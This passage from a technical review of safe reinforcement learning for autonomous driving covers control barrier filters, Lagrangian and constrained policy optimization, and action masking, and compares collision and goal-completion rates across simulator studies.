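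The proofs also assume that the state is known. Krasowski and colleagues assume full observability with bounded precision, so sensors may be slightly wrong but may not miss anything. Even small errors change how hard the car must brake. In the first barrier example, the filter required braking at 1.39 metres per second squared. If the true gap is 48 metres instead of 50, the correct value is 1.94. If the gap is right but the car ahead is travelling at 18 metres per second instead of 20, the correct value is 2.5. A designer who knows that the errors never exceed 2 metres and 2 metres per second can use the worst combination and brake at 3.06. This margin does not help with a pedestrian the sensors have not detected, because the filter has no gap to put into its formula.

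Limits on how others behave are just as important. The corrected barrier of Ames and colleagues relies on a maximum braking rate for the car ahead, and reachable sets rely on similar limits for every nearby vehicle. These proofs, like the RSS proof for a single lane, do not cover vehicles that cut in. Krasowski and colleagues note that researchers often weaken the goal to legal safety, which, like RSS, does not count violations that others cause and the car cannot avoid.

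A barrier condition can at least help the ego vehicle recover after a cut-in. Suppose another car moves in 35 metres ahead, with both vehicles travelling at 25 metres per second, and h drops to −10 metres. With κ = 0.5, the condition requires h to rise at a rate of at least 5 metres per second, so the ego vehicle must brake at 2.78 metres per second squared. The required braking eases as the gap recovers. The ego vehicle has broken the every-step constraint, but the filter restores the distance without an emergency stop.

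The last assumption, made in the standard barrier proof, is that the filter adjusts the acceleration continuously. In practice, a computer calculates a command and holds it until it calculates the next. Suppose the ego vehicle is exactly at its headway limit, travelling at 25 metres per second behind a car travelling at 20. The filter commands braking at 2.78 metres per second squared, which is just enough to stay at the limit. If the car ahead starts to brake at 8 metres per second squared immediately afterwards, the filter cannot react until its next calculation. If the interval between calculations is an eighth of a second, the gap is 4 centimetres too short by then. With an interval of a full second, it would be 2.6 metres too short, because the error grows with the square of the interval.

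*Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (Bahati, Ong and Ames, 2023) reports violations of this kind in a cruise-control simulation. When the car started exactly at its distance limit, the standard filter failed to keep it within the limit at every sampling frequency shown, even though the car ahead kept a constant speed. Faster sampling makes the violations smaller but is not guaranteed to eliminate them.

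Bahati and colleagues add a term to each command that pushes h upwards, which in this case means less acceleration or more braking. They prove that the car then keeps to the original limit between calculations as well, provided that the filter samples fast enough. The required sampling rate depends on several constants that are hard to find in practice, such as a bound on how quickly the state can change. They therefore also propose recalculating the command whenever the barrier condition is about to fail, instead of at fixed intervals. This requires the system to monitor the condition continuously, but they prove that there is always a minimum time between recalculations, so the computer never has to produce infinitely many commands in a finite time.

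## Simulator experiments in which the system is taught the limit

A safety filter needs a model of the car and limits on how other road users move. Researchers can do without both if they build the distance limit into the training procedure and let the car carry out whatever action the policy chooses. The system then learns which actions break the limit by trying them, so a simulator is the natural place to train it.

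### Adjusting the penalty weight

The most common method uses a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight that the training procedure adjusts as it goes. Training repeats four steps:

1. The system drives a batch of episodes with its current policy.
2. The training procedure works out the average cost per drive and compares it with the budget.
3. It raises the weight if the cost is over the budget and lowers it if the cost is under, but never below zero.
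4. It updates the policy to increase the reward minus the weight times the cost.

The third step is

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J − d))

where λ is the weight, J the average cost, d the budget and η a step size.

Suppose that the cost is the number of steps in a drive with a gap below 10 metres, the budget is 1 and the step size is 0.25. A constant weight of 2 would eventually bring the cost down to the budget, but each update changes the policy only a little. Three rounds might go like this:

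| Round | Average cost | Excess over budget | Weight after the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 7 | 6 | 3.50 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 4.25 |

The weight reaches the correct value after the first round. It keeps rising because the policy has not yet adjusted to it, and by the third round it is more than twice the correct value. It stops rising only when the cost falls to the budget of 1, and by then it is pushing the policy towards far too much caution. The weight then falls slowly, because the cost can be 8 over the budget but never more than 1 under it. It drops by at most 0.25 per round, so it needs at least nine rounds to get from 4.25 back to 2. In the meantime, the car hangs back or does not merge. A smaller step size reduces the overshoot, but the car then spends more rounds with too low a weight.

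With a budget of zero, the weight can never fall, because no drive has a negative cost. A strict distance limit corresponds to a budget of zero, so this rule cannot correct the weight if it rises too high under such a limit.

*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sets the weight with PID, a rule from control engineering. The plain rule in effect adds up all past excesses. PID also includes a term proportional to the present excess, which disappears as soon as the cost meets the budget, and another that responds when the cost is rising. If the coefficients were 0.2 for the present excess and 0.1 for the sum of excesses, the costs in the table would give weights of 2.4, 2.6 and 2.3. The weight would already be falling in the third round, while the cost was still over the budget.

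### Limiting each change to the policy

Constrained policy optimization, an algorithm from 2017, is designed to keep the policy within its budget at every update. It uses drives made with the current policy to predict the reward and cost of other policies. These predictions are reliable only for small changes, so the search is limited to policies whose choices of action are close to those of the current one. The algorithm then selects the policy with the highest predicted reward among those whose predicted cost, plus a calculated margin for error, is within the budget.

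For example, the current policy might have an average cost of 0.6, with a budget of 1. A proposed update is expected to add 0.3 to the cost, with an error of up to 0.2. The cost could therefore reach 1.1, so the algorithm rejects the update. An update half as large is expected to add 0.15, with an error of up to 0.1. The cost would then be at most 0.85, so the algorithm accepts it.

An untrained driving policy usually starts so far over its cost budget that no small update can bring it under. The algorithm then makes recovery updates, which only reduce the cost. The car keeps breaking the limit until this phase ends.

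The original algorithm limits the average total cost of a drive. The every-step variant, from Zhao and colleagues' paper on state-wise constrained policy optimization, limits the highest cost at any single step of a drive. Using a separate constraint for every step would make the calculation grow almost with the cube of the drive's length. The variant avoids this by recording the highest cost so far and counting only increases to it. In the next table, the required distance is 10 metres and the cost is the shortfall as a fraction of that distance.

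| Step | Gap (m) | Cost | Worst so far | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The increases add up to 0.5, the worst cost of the drive. Because the worst cost is now a sum over steps, methods designed for total costs can handle it with little change. The policy has to observe the worst cost so far as part of its state, since the next increase depends on it.

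A moment in a drive adds to the cost only if it is worse than every earlier moment. Tailgating at 2 metres for six seconds therefore adds the same cost as doing so for an eighth of a second. This also makes learning harder, because most of the values the system has to predict are zero. Zhao and colleagues discard some of these zeros during training, which led to higher rewards and costs closer to zero in a drone task.

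The constraint still applies to an average over drives. If the worst cost in each drive may average at most 0.1, a policy that crashes in nine drives out of 100 and keeps its distance in the rest averages 0.09 and satisfies the constraint. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that violations remain possible in use, and leave a limit on the largest possible cost to future work.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots, not cars. The robots included a rolling point, a four-legged walker, a drone and a humanoid, and each had to reach a goal. A robot incurred a cost when it entered a marked hazard or hit a pillar, so the cost depended on contact, not distance. Every constrained method had a cost limit of zero. After training, the every-step method came close to zero cost in nearly all the tasks. Zhao and colleagues report that none of the constrained baselines did, including constrained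 policy optimization and a Lagrangian method.

The humanoid was a partial exception, with the lowest cost per step but a higher cost per episode than several baselines, because its detours around hazards took longer. Zhao and colleagues checked the predicted upper limit on the worst cost during training in one task. It held well except at the start, when approximation errors made the predicted and true values overlap.

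### Costs that count collisions

The simplest cost for a driving system is a count of crashes. *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) assigns a cost of 1 to each collision or departure from the lane. Its experiments used MetaDrive, a driving simulator that assembles random road maps, and tested the system on 20 maps not used in training.

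The method has two Lagrange multipliers. One enforces a budget on the total cost of a drive, which depends on collisions and lane departures. The other belongs to a learned check that uses rules on speed, heading and time to collision to identify dangerous states in the next five steps. This check reacts earlier than the cost does.

The table gives results after training. PPO and TRPO are standard policy-gradient methods, and TRPO limits the size of each update.

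| Method | Reached destination | Cost per drive |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 71% | 15.25 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 63% | 2.56 |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 27% | 1.57 |
| Long- and short-term constraints | 91% | 1.31 |

The multipliers cut the cost by more than 80 per cent compared with plain PPO, but the cars also reached their destinations less often. The combined method avoided this drop, but its cost was only 0.26 lower than TRPO's, with a standard deviation of about 1 for each. More importantly, a cost of 1.31 means more than one collision or lane departure per drive, even after training.

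In a separate test at intersections, the combined method completed all 50 drives but did not always drive safely, with an average cost of 0.64.

By late 2025, researchers were running such comparisons on recorded traffic. *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (Keswani and Bhattacharyya, 2025) used MetaDrive to replay scenes from two collections of real drives, nuPlan and one from the robotaxi company Waymo. The other vehicles could react to the ego vehicle. For each collection, the system was trained on 5,000 scenes and tested on 1,000 others.

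The penalty was 2 for a collision or for leaving the road. Keswani and Bhattacharyya added a network that estimates how many steps remain before the next violation, up to 60 steps ahead, and gave this estimate to the policy as an extra input. The policy receives a warning, but there is still no penalty for a near miss. The network also has to learn from the system's own violations.

They tried this with five training algorithms. The table shows the average cost per scene after training, without and with the prediction.

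| Algorithm | Waymo, without | Waymo, with | nuPlan, without | nuPlan, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained policy optimization | 2.00 | 1.52 | 3.26 | 1.33 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 2.03 | 1.54 | 1.57 | 1.15 |
| TRPO with a PID multiplier | 1.15 | 1.22 | 2.49 | 5.17 |
| OnCRPO | 2.61 | 1.60 | 1.56 | 3.52 |
| P3O, a penalty method | 1.96 | 1.25 | 3.24 | 2.75 |

The prediction lowered the cost in seven of the ten comparisons and more than doubled it in two. On nuPlan, it made PPO with a multiplier safer but reduced the share of scenes in which the system reached its destination from 72 to 66 per cent.

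The prediction helped most clearly when the sensors were unreliable. When Keswani and Bhattacharyya added random noise to the distance readings, the cost of constrained policy optimization rose from about 2 to over 10 even at fairly low noise levels. With the prediction, it stayed below 3.

P3O's results support the view that a penalty can compete with a constraint. On the Waymo scenes, its cost without the prediction was about the same as constrained policy optimization's, and its success rate with the prediction was 93 per cent, the highest of all.

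None of the policies came close to the low cost of human driving. The recorded human drives, replayed in the same simulator, had an average cost of 0.16 on the Waymo scenes and 0.07 on nuPlan. The lowest cost for a learned policy tested on the collection it had trained on was 1.15.

### Costs that count predicted danger

A system that receives a cost only when it collides can't easily identify which earlier action was the mistake. Jiang and colleagues instead assign the cost as soon as the car can no longer be saved. In their simulation, a car approaches a stationary obstacle on a road with a friction coefficient of 0.3, well below that of dry asphalt. The policy, which controls only the steering, has to guide the car around the obstacle and back into its lane without skidding.

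The cost is based on an estimate of the safe set. Calculating this set exactly is impractical for a car near the limit of its grip, because it means covering every combination of position, speed and rotation. Jiang and colleagues instead trained a network on more than 300 avoidance manoeuvres by professional test drivers. For each situation, the network estimates the worst violation that would occur even with the best possible driving. A violation means touching the obstacle or losing stability. The cost is zero inside the estimated safe set and rises to 1 outside it.

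This cost is triggered by predicted risk, but it works like a minimum distance that increases with speed. The forbidden area extends further in front of the obstacle at 15 metres per second than at 10.

Jiang and colleagues compared the full method with two variants. One kept the PID rule but based the cost only on the present situation, so the cost rose only when the car had touched the obstacle or lost stability, or was about to. The other kept the learned safe set but used the plain rule for the weight. After training, all three avoided the obstacle in every run, but only the full method always reached the target point beyond it. The variant with the plain rule reached it in 90 per cent of runs and the variant without the safe set in 70 per cent.

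These percentages are averages over ten random seeds, so the difference between 90 and 100 per cent could come from a single seed. The larger gap between 70 and 100 per cent suggests that the earlier warning mattered more than the better weight rule. During training, reward dropped markedly early on and fluctuated more under the plain rule, which fits the overshoot in the three-round example.

At an intersection the danger comes from moving vehicles, so the cost has to depend on a forecast of where they will go. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Leng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) assumes that every other vehicle keeps its speed and rate of turn. It enlarges the vehicles' outlines by 20 to 50 per cent and assigns a cost wherever the predicted outlines overlap. At 50 per cent, a car 2 metres wide gains half a metre on each side, so the enlargement acts as a small minimum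 distance.

Leng and colleagues trained each method for 10,000 episodes at a simulated intersection without traffic lights, then tested it on 500 episodes each of turning left, going straight and turning right. The table gives the average collision rate after training, counting leaving the road as a collision. SAC is another standard learning algorithm.

| Method | Collision rate after training |
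|---|---|
| Constrained policy optimization | 25.9% |
| PPO with a distance penalty | 20.9% |
| SAC with a distance penalty | 13.7% |
| SAC with a Lagrange multiplier | 12.6% |
| Leng and colleagues' method | 1.6% |

The distance penalty applies when another vehicle is within half a metre. The comparison between the two SAC versions comes closest to testing a penalty against a constraint, and their results were nearly equal, at 13.7 and 12.6 per cent, with standard deviations of about 4 points. Constrained policy optimization did worse than both penalty methods.

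The 1.6 per cent collision rate reflects more than the multiplier. Leng and colleagues' method also corrects actions while the system learns, using a learned estimate of their risk, so it is partly a filter. It also has a network designed to pick out the vehicles that matter, which the baselines lacked. The collision rate was 4.3 per cent with that network but without the constraint and the corrections, and 7.6 per cent with the constraint and the corrections but an ordinary network. Better perception of the scene therefore helped more than the other two combined.

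A predicted-risk cost can also account for who would be hurt. *Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) multiplies the probability of a collision by the expected harm and uses the result as the cost in a Lagrangian method. Harm depends on how much the collision changes each party's speed. If a 1,500-kilogram car hits an 80-kilogram pedestrian at 10 metres per second, the formula gives a change of about 9.5 metres per second for the pedestrian and 0.5 for the car. A cost that covered only the risk to the ego vehicle would therefore be very small for this collision.

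Their collision probability is zero unless the predicted outlines overlap. A car passing a cyclist at 20 centimetres therefore has a collision probability of zero if both are expected to hold their course, whereas a minimum-distance constraint would forbid the pass. Li and Okhrin also found that the cost was close to zero most of the time, with occasional spikes. To make sure the system learns from the spikes, they replay experiences more often when its predictions about them were wrong.

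### Learning from the worst drives

Another way to give rare accidents more weight is to change what the system maximises. In *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) train a system to predict the whole range of returns an action might bring, and to choose the action with the highest average over its worst quarter of returns. The full framework includes a barrier filter, but they also tested it without one.

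That version has no constraint, but its reward includes a penalty of 50 for a collision and a smaller one that starts when another vehicle is within 2 metres, so distance is the main trigger. The next table compares it with three other trained learners at a simulated intersection. In the dense test, traffic was about 50 per cent heavier and the car always had to turn left. A violation is a drive that ends in a collision or another serious failure.

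| Method | Violations, normal | Violations, dense | Timed out, normal | Timed out, dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no constraint | 21.1% | 35.3% | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| Lagrange multiplier | 12.4% | 23.1% | 13.1% | 9.4% |
| Multiplier that varies with the situation | 13.6% | 22.3% | 22.1% | 21.6% |
| Worst-quarter learner, no filter | 10.1% | 15.5% | 0.1% | 1.2% |

In normal traffic, the Lagrange multiplier reduced violations by about two-fifths, but the car got stuck almost four times as often. The share of successful crossings hardly changed, from 75.4 per cent without a constraint to 74.5 per cent with the multiplier. An overshooting weight would make the car too cautious, which could explain why it got stuck more often, but the experiment does not identify the cause. The worst-quarter learner had fewer violations and almost never got stuck.

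A well-designed penalty therefore outperformed two kinds of constraint in this simulator, but the advantage may not extend to very rare crashes. In the earlier overtaking example, policy A crashes once in 10,000 attempts, while policy B never crashes but abandons 5 per cent of its attempts. With a crash penalty of 100, the worst quarter of attempts averages about 0.96 under A and 0.80 under B, so A still ranks higher. The penalty at which the ranking flips is still 499, because the three-quarters of attempts left out are successful overtakes under both policies. Averaging over a smaller share of attempts, such as the worst 1 per cent, would eventually favour B, but Li and colleagues found that too much emphasis on bad outcomes made their car freeze in ordinary traffic.

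### Violations during training

Most of these studies report exact figures only for the finished policy and show training as curves. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the cost of plain PPO stayed above 10 per episode throughout ten million training steps. The two methods with a single multiplier did better, but Hu and colleagues observe that cars using these methods often got stuck in dangerous situations during training. The combined method did not start with a low cost, but reached one quickly.

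The test results from Leng and colleagues' intersection give a rough estimate of the number of crashes during training. The Lagrangian learner crashed in 12.6 per cent of its test drives. If its average crash rate over 10,000 training episodes was no lower, it crashed at least 1,260 times while learning. By the same reasoning, Leng and colleagues' own method crashed at least 160 times, even with its corrections.

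These comparisons are informative because the methods drive in the same simulator with the same traffic, but the ranking can change when the traffic does. Among the systems that Keswani and Bhattacharyya trained on Waymo scenes without the prediction, TRPO with a PID multiplier had the lowest cost (1.15) when tested on other Waymo scenes but the highest (9.70) on nuPlan scenes. The simulated drivers may also be more cooperative than real ones. In the intersection simulations of Leng and colleagues and of Li and colleagues, the other vehicles look two seconds ahead and give way according to priority.

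The tests are also far too small to detect rare crashes. If each of Jiang and colleagues' ten seeds is one run, a policy with no collisions in all ten could still have a true collision rate of up to 26 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Leng and colleagues tested each method on 1,500 crossings. A policy with no collisions in that test could still crash up to once in every 500 crossings.

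## Simulator experiments in which unsafe actions are blocked

If a safety filter checks every action, the ego vehicle should cause no collisions even on its first drives, when it acts at random. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich tested this in a series of experiments on recorded traffic, and the cars with the filter caused no collisions in training or testing. This result depends on what counts as causing a collision. The filter did not reduce performance in one motorway experiment, but at two city junctions it more than halved the share of drives that reached their goal.

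### Driving among recorded cars

Krasowski, Wang and Althoff (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction*, trained a lane-changing system on highD, a collection of drone recordings of German motorways. They divided 5.1 hours of traffic into scenes of about 12.5 seconds, using four-fifths for training and the rest for testing. In each scene, they replaced one car with the ego vehicle, which had to reach the spot where that car had finished. A safety filter masked any action whose path crossed the reachable set of another car, and a cruise controller proven safe took over when no actions remained.

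The other cars replay their recorded movements, so they cannot react to the ego vehicle. Suppose the recorded driver whom the ego vehicle replaces was travelling at 30 metres per second, and another car was following 30 metres behind at the same speed. If the ego vehicle slows to 25 metres per second, the car behind continues at 30 and hits it about six seconds later, although a real driver would normally have braked. Krasowski and colleagues exclude such scenes from their results. The ego vehicle remains responsible for its distance to the car ahead and, after a lane change, to the car behind.

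These excluded collisions can be common. In a later study, *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis*, Wang and Althoff sent random actions through a filter in 2,816 motorway scenes of 40 seconds each. The ego vehicle caused no collisions, but other cars caused one in 11.5 per cent of the scenes. In a further 17.6 per cent, the filter found no safe plan at the outset. Without those scenes, the share with a collision caused by another car rises to about one in seven. It should be lower for a trained policy, which drives less erratically.

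Excluding these collisions is reasonable when the recorded driver would have braked in reality. However, it may also hide rear-end collisions that the car would provoke by braking whenever it cannot verify an action. Replayed traffic cannot show how often real drivers would avoid them.

Wang and Althoff then removed most of the scenes that had no safe plan at the start, which left 2,352 for training and testing. Humans had driven all of the removed scenes, so the filter's standard was sometimes stricter than ordinary driving. In the remaining scenes, the filtered system never caused a collision or left the road during training. Without the filter, the same system crashed or left the road almost every time during the first third of its training.

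Wang (2022), in *Ensuring Safety of Learning-Based Motion Planners Using Control Barrier Functions*, tested a barrier filter that adjusts acceleration and steering. The experiment used 3,000 scenes from the highD dataset, each 40 seconds long, with 70 per cent used for training. The filtered system had no accidents during training, while the unfiltered one still collided in about 5 per cent of drives after its learning had settled.

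The 900 test scenes in Wang's experiment amount to at most 10 hours of driving and are too few to rule out a true rate of one collision per 300 scenes. The absence of collisions mainly confirms that the software carries out the checks the proof requires and that real drivers rarely exceeded the assumed limits on their motion.

These studies do not report how often the filter blocked an action, but lane changes give an indirect measure for the masking system. At the start of training, the unfiltered cars changed lane about five times per scene and the filtered cars about once. As training continued, the rate settled at about one lane change in every five scenes, twice the recorded drivers' rate.

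### The cost on motorways

Critics usually complain that safety filters make a car drive too cautiously, so the table shows how often the motorway systems reached their goals in tests as well as how often they collided. The masking system appears twice because Krasowski and colleagues tried two neural networks, one with a memory of earlier moments and one without.

| Experiment | Collisions, no filter | Collisions, filter | Reached goal, no filter | Reached goal, filter |
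|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking, network with memory | 1.3% | 0% | 95.0% | 87.5% |
| Masking, network without memory | 0.8% | 0% | 97.1% | 75.4% |
| Barrier filter, recorded traffic | 3.1% | 0% | 83.4% | 93.2% |
| Barrier filter, reacting traffic | 0.9% | 0% | 88.0% | 68.8% |

The masked cars' average speeds were almost identical to those of the human drivers they had replaced. Krasowski and colleagues find that the cars were more cautious than normal drivers mainly in dense traffic, where the reachable sets of the other cars leave little free space. The goals may also have favoured the unfiltered cars, because the human drivers who set those goals sometimes broke the safe distance that the filter enforced.

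In recorded traffic, the car reached its goal more often with the barrier filter than without it. Wang attributes this to an easier learning problem, since the filter handled safety, leaving the policy to learn how to reach the goal. In SUMO, a traffic simulator in which other cars react to the self-driving car, the filter instead reduced the completion rate by 19 percentage points. Wang had trained both systems on recorded traffic, so part of this reduction may come from the change of setting, although the unfiltered system did slightly better in SUMO than on the recordings.

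One reason the drawbacks were modest is that the distance limits were short. In the masking study, the safe distance assumes that both cars can brake at 11.5 metres per second squared and that the ego vehicle reacts in 0.32 seconds. When both cars travel at 25 metres per second, the braking terms cancel and the required gap is 8 metres. At the same speeds, the RSS example required 58.2 metres, and a headway of 1.8 seconds requires 45 metres.

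Few cars can brake at 11.5 metres per second squared. If the ego vehicle braked at only 8 metres per second squared while the car ahead braked at 11.5, the masking study's reasoning would give a gap of 19.9 metres instead of 8 metres. The guarantee holds in the simulator because the simulated car brakes at the filter's assumed rate, but a real car would need more room.

Wang's limit is similar. The barrier function h is the gap that would remain if both cars braked equally hard to a stop, with no reaction time. If the car ahead brakes fully while the ego vehicle holds its speed v, h falls by v metres per second, because the ego vehicle's stopping point moves forward at that speed while the other car's stays fixed. The filter lets h fall by at most 3h per second, so the ego vehicle can hold its speed only if h is at least v/3. At 25 metres per second, it may therefore hold its speed as close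 as 8.3 metres behind a car travelling equally fast.

These experiments show that a filter enforcing a minimum gap of about 8 metres can leave motorway driving largely unchanged. They do not show this for a filter that enforces the RSS distance with cautious parameters, which would intervene even when the ego vehicle kept a two-second gap of 50 metres.

Masking also required much more computation. A training step took 5.46 seconds with the filter and 0.112 without it, because the filter plans and checks a path for every available action. The filtered systems learned in one million steps instead of three million, but their training still took about 16 times as long.

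### The cost at city junctions

The largest losses came at junctions. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets*, Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff trained separate systems for two crossroads and a T-junction in Aachen. They used about 4,800 scenes of recorded traffic, 70 per cent of them for training. The filter is the junction mask described earlier, which chooses among 63 actions. It checks the distances to other cars when following and changing lanes, and it forbids the ego vehicle from entering a junction if another car could occupy the area that the ego vehicle's path crosses.

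Krasowski and colleagues also trained systems with only one of the checks. The table gives the share of test drives that reached the goal and, in brackets, the share in which the ego vehicle caused a collision.

| Checks in force | Bendplatz crossroads | Frankenburg crossroads | Heckstraße T-junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 65.9% (4.1%) | 44.4% (7.2%) | 75.0% (1.4%) |
| Following and lane changes | 75.8% (1.9%) | 54.6% (4.6%) | 71.2% (2.4%) |
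| Junction entry | 43.3% (4.5%) | 30.4% (4.9%) | 51.7% (2.4%) |
| Both | 29.9% (0%) | 25.3% (0%) | 28.8% (0%) |

Only the full filter eliminated collisions, in training as well as in testing, but the car completed fewer than a third of its drives with it. Much of this loss came from the junction check, which on its own reduced completions by about a third at each site without reliably reducing collisions. The check on following and lane changes raised completions by about 10 percentage points at both crossroads. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that the system learns better when it has fewer, safer actions to choose from.

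Krasowski and colleagues left out a fourth site, a more complex T-junction, because the filtered car mostly stopped there and could not reach its goal. Including it would have made the figures worse. Their check ignores traffic lights and signs, so the car has to wait even for drivers who should yield to it.

The test that produced the zero collision rate was also easier than a real junction in other ways. Krasowski and colleagues removed pedestrians and cyclists from the recordings and gave the system the exact position and speed of every car. They also left out scenes that started in an unsafe state, and some in which another car appeared close to the ego vehicle just after the start.

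### Learning from what the filter allows

A filter that blocks unsafe actions can make a car overcautious if the car plans without accounting for the filter. Suppose the car can stay in its lane for a reward of 2, or move left and then choose between two actions. Squeezing into a gap there earns 3 but is unsafe, and dropping back earns 1. An ordinary learner gives the left lane a value of 3, the reward for the best action there. The car moves left, the filter blocks the gap, and the car drops back for a reward of 1, less than the 2 it would have earned by staying in its lane.

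Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Constrained Q-learning*, solve this problem by applying the constraint during learning as well as when the car acts. In Q-learning, the learner's estimate of the total reward from action a in state s is written Q(s, a). After each step, it moves towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. In the constrained version, the maximum runs only over the safe actions. The left lane is then worth 1 instead of 3, so the car stays where it is and earns 2.

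When unsafe actions are blocked during training, the ordinary update can still use their estimated values. If the car never squeezes into the gap, the learner gets no experience to correct its estimate for that action. A high estimate then raises the estimated value of the left lane, even though the car can never collect the reward.

In small decision problems of this kind, the constrained update needed 25 per cent fewer samples than a learner with an infinite penalty for unsafe states when there was one tempting unsafe route, and up to 90 per cent fewer when there were ten. The constraint excludes these routes from the start, so the learner does not need samples to learn that each one is bad, as the penalised learner does.

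Kalweit and colleagues also trained a system to change lanes in SUMO. It learned from a fixed set of 500,000 steps collected by a randomly exploring policy, so this experiment does not test a filter during live training. SUMO's controller handled the car's speed and its distance to the car ahead, while the learned policy chose only whether to keep its lane, move left or move right.

The constraints required safe lane changes, driving on the right when there was room, and at most two lane changes in 10 seconds. Over ten training runs, only the system with the constrained update obeyed all three at every step, and it drove close to its desired speed. The system that applied the constraints only when choosing an action never changed lanes. With weighted penalties, tested at 50 settings of the weights, the car drove either fast with many violations or slowly with few.

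All the systems blocked unsafe lane changes when choosing actions, so the comparison is more about keeping right and comfort than collisions. A car can obey a filter and still drive badly because it learned the value of its actions as if the filter did not exist, which makes the comparison relevant to over-caution.

Wang also tried informing the learner by subtracting reward in proportion to how far the filter had to change an action. The system then needed much less correction during training. In SUMO, where the surrounding traffic reacts, the filter had lowered the completion rate from 88.0 to 68.8 per cent, and the penalty raised it to 82.4. On recorded traffic, where the filter had done no harm, the penalty lowered the rate from 93.2 to 88.1 per cent.

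### Masking, replacing or projecting

Besides masking unsafe actions, a filter can replace them with actions from another source, such as a fallback controller, or project them onto the nearest safe action, as barrier filters do. The survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* compares all three methods on two control tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a four-rotor drone. Replacement performed best, although it is comparatively simple to build. Subtracting reward whenever the filter intervened also improved training, as it did for Wang in SUMO. Neither task involves other road users, so the ranking may not hold in traffic.

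On motorway recordings, Wang's projection system reached its goal in 93.2 per cent of test scenes, compared with 85.7 per cent for the group's earlier masking system. Neither caused a collision. We cannot attribute the difference to projection alone, because Wang's system controlled acceleration and steering directly, while the masking system chose only between lane manoeuvres.

Yan and colleagues compare several designs on the same simulated two-lane road. Their own framework uses the safe distance to shape the reward and to block actions. The reward is the car's speed as a fraction of its target speed while the required gaps hold, and zero otherwise. A lookup table lists which actions the car may take for each combination of safe and unsafe gaps to its four neighbours. The framework checks actions against this table, including random exploratory ones. If an action fails, another network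 chooses from the actions that remain.

The lookup table is not a proof of safety. It uses the gaps before the action instead of the gaps the action would leave. When the gaps ahead and behind are both too short and no lane change is allowed, the only permitted action is to hold speed, which may not prevent a collision.

The next table shows the percentage of drives without a collision in ordinary traffic and in traffic where neighbouring cars sometimes forced their way into the ego vehicle's lane. The fourth system tries the policy's actions from best to worst and takes the first that passes a safety check, which has the same effect as masking.

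| System | Training, ordinary | Test, ordinary | Training, forced lane changes | Test, forced lane changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty only | 0 | 8.6 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Lagrange multiplier | 89.5 | 96.9 | 79.2 | 37.9 |
| Rule-based driver replaces unsafe actions | 91.4 | 89.1 | 46.9 | 78.1 |
| Best action that passes | 100 | 100 | 75.5 | 38.0 |
| Yan and colleagues' framework | 100 | 100 | 100 | 92.9 |

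In ordinary traffic, choosing the best action that passed the safety check worked better than handing over to a rule-based driver. In tests with forced lane changes, the rule-based driver did better by 40 percentage points. A car that cuts in can leave the policy with no safe action, and the outcome then depends on the system's fallback.

Yan and colleagues also tested their framework on forced lane changes with parts of it removed. Without the networks that block unsafe actions, the share of test drives without a collision fell from 92.9 to 38.8 per cent. Without the shaped reward, it fell only to 87.1 per cent, so blocking contributed far more to safety than the reward did.

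Even the full framework had collisions in 7.1 per cent of these tests, and in 13.4 per cent of tests on a road with more lanes. It had no collisions during training on the two-lane road under the same kind of disturbance, and the paper does not explain the difference. The safe distance, like the RSS proof for a single lane, does not cover cars that cut in.

### Filters that check a forecast

Some recent filters check an action against a forecast of what other cars will probably do, instead of everything they could do. *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) simulates a slip road with a 70-metre merging zone, where the other cars react to the traffic around them. Before each action, a predictive controller works out the ego vehicle's path, and the filter checks the next five time steps for a collision. If it finds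 one, the ego vehicle slows down instead. A Lagrange multiplier also limits the average cost, which reflects predicted collisions and trouble merging.

They trained each system for 500,000 steps and tested it on 400 drives at each of three traffic densities. These are the results in the densest traffic:

| System | Collisions | Average cost | Successful merges | Time to merge (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
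| No constraint | 1.0% | 0.44 | 94.5% | 11.59 |
| Multiplier | 0.3% | 0.23 | 97.2% | 12.08 |
| Multiplier and filter | 1.0% | 0.02 | 98.3% | 12.33 |
| Multiplier, filter and improved value estimates | 0.3% | 0.02 | 99.0% | 11.87 |

Adding the filter to the multiplier cut the average cost by more than 90 per cent but did not reduce collisions. With 400 drives, the difference between collision rates of 0.3 and 1.0 per cent is about three collisions, too few to rank the systems. The filter clearly kept the car out of situations that are dangerous by the cost measure. It made the car only slightly more cautious, since the full system merged 0.28 seconds later than the unconstrained one.

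Li and colleagues report that the filter and the cost limit reduced violations during training, but do not claim to have eliminated them. They suggest adding collision constraints to the controller that steers the car, which would require more computation.

*Brain-SAD* (Rong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) switches between an average-cost constraint and direct correction of actions. The system simulates how the traffic around the ego vehicle might develop and turns the predicted danger into a number called a fear signal. When the signal is low, a long-term policy balances reward against the expected cost of each action. When it is high, a short-term policy projects the action onto a safe region. The region's boundary tightens or loosens according to the risk from nearby vehicles.

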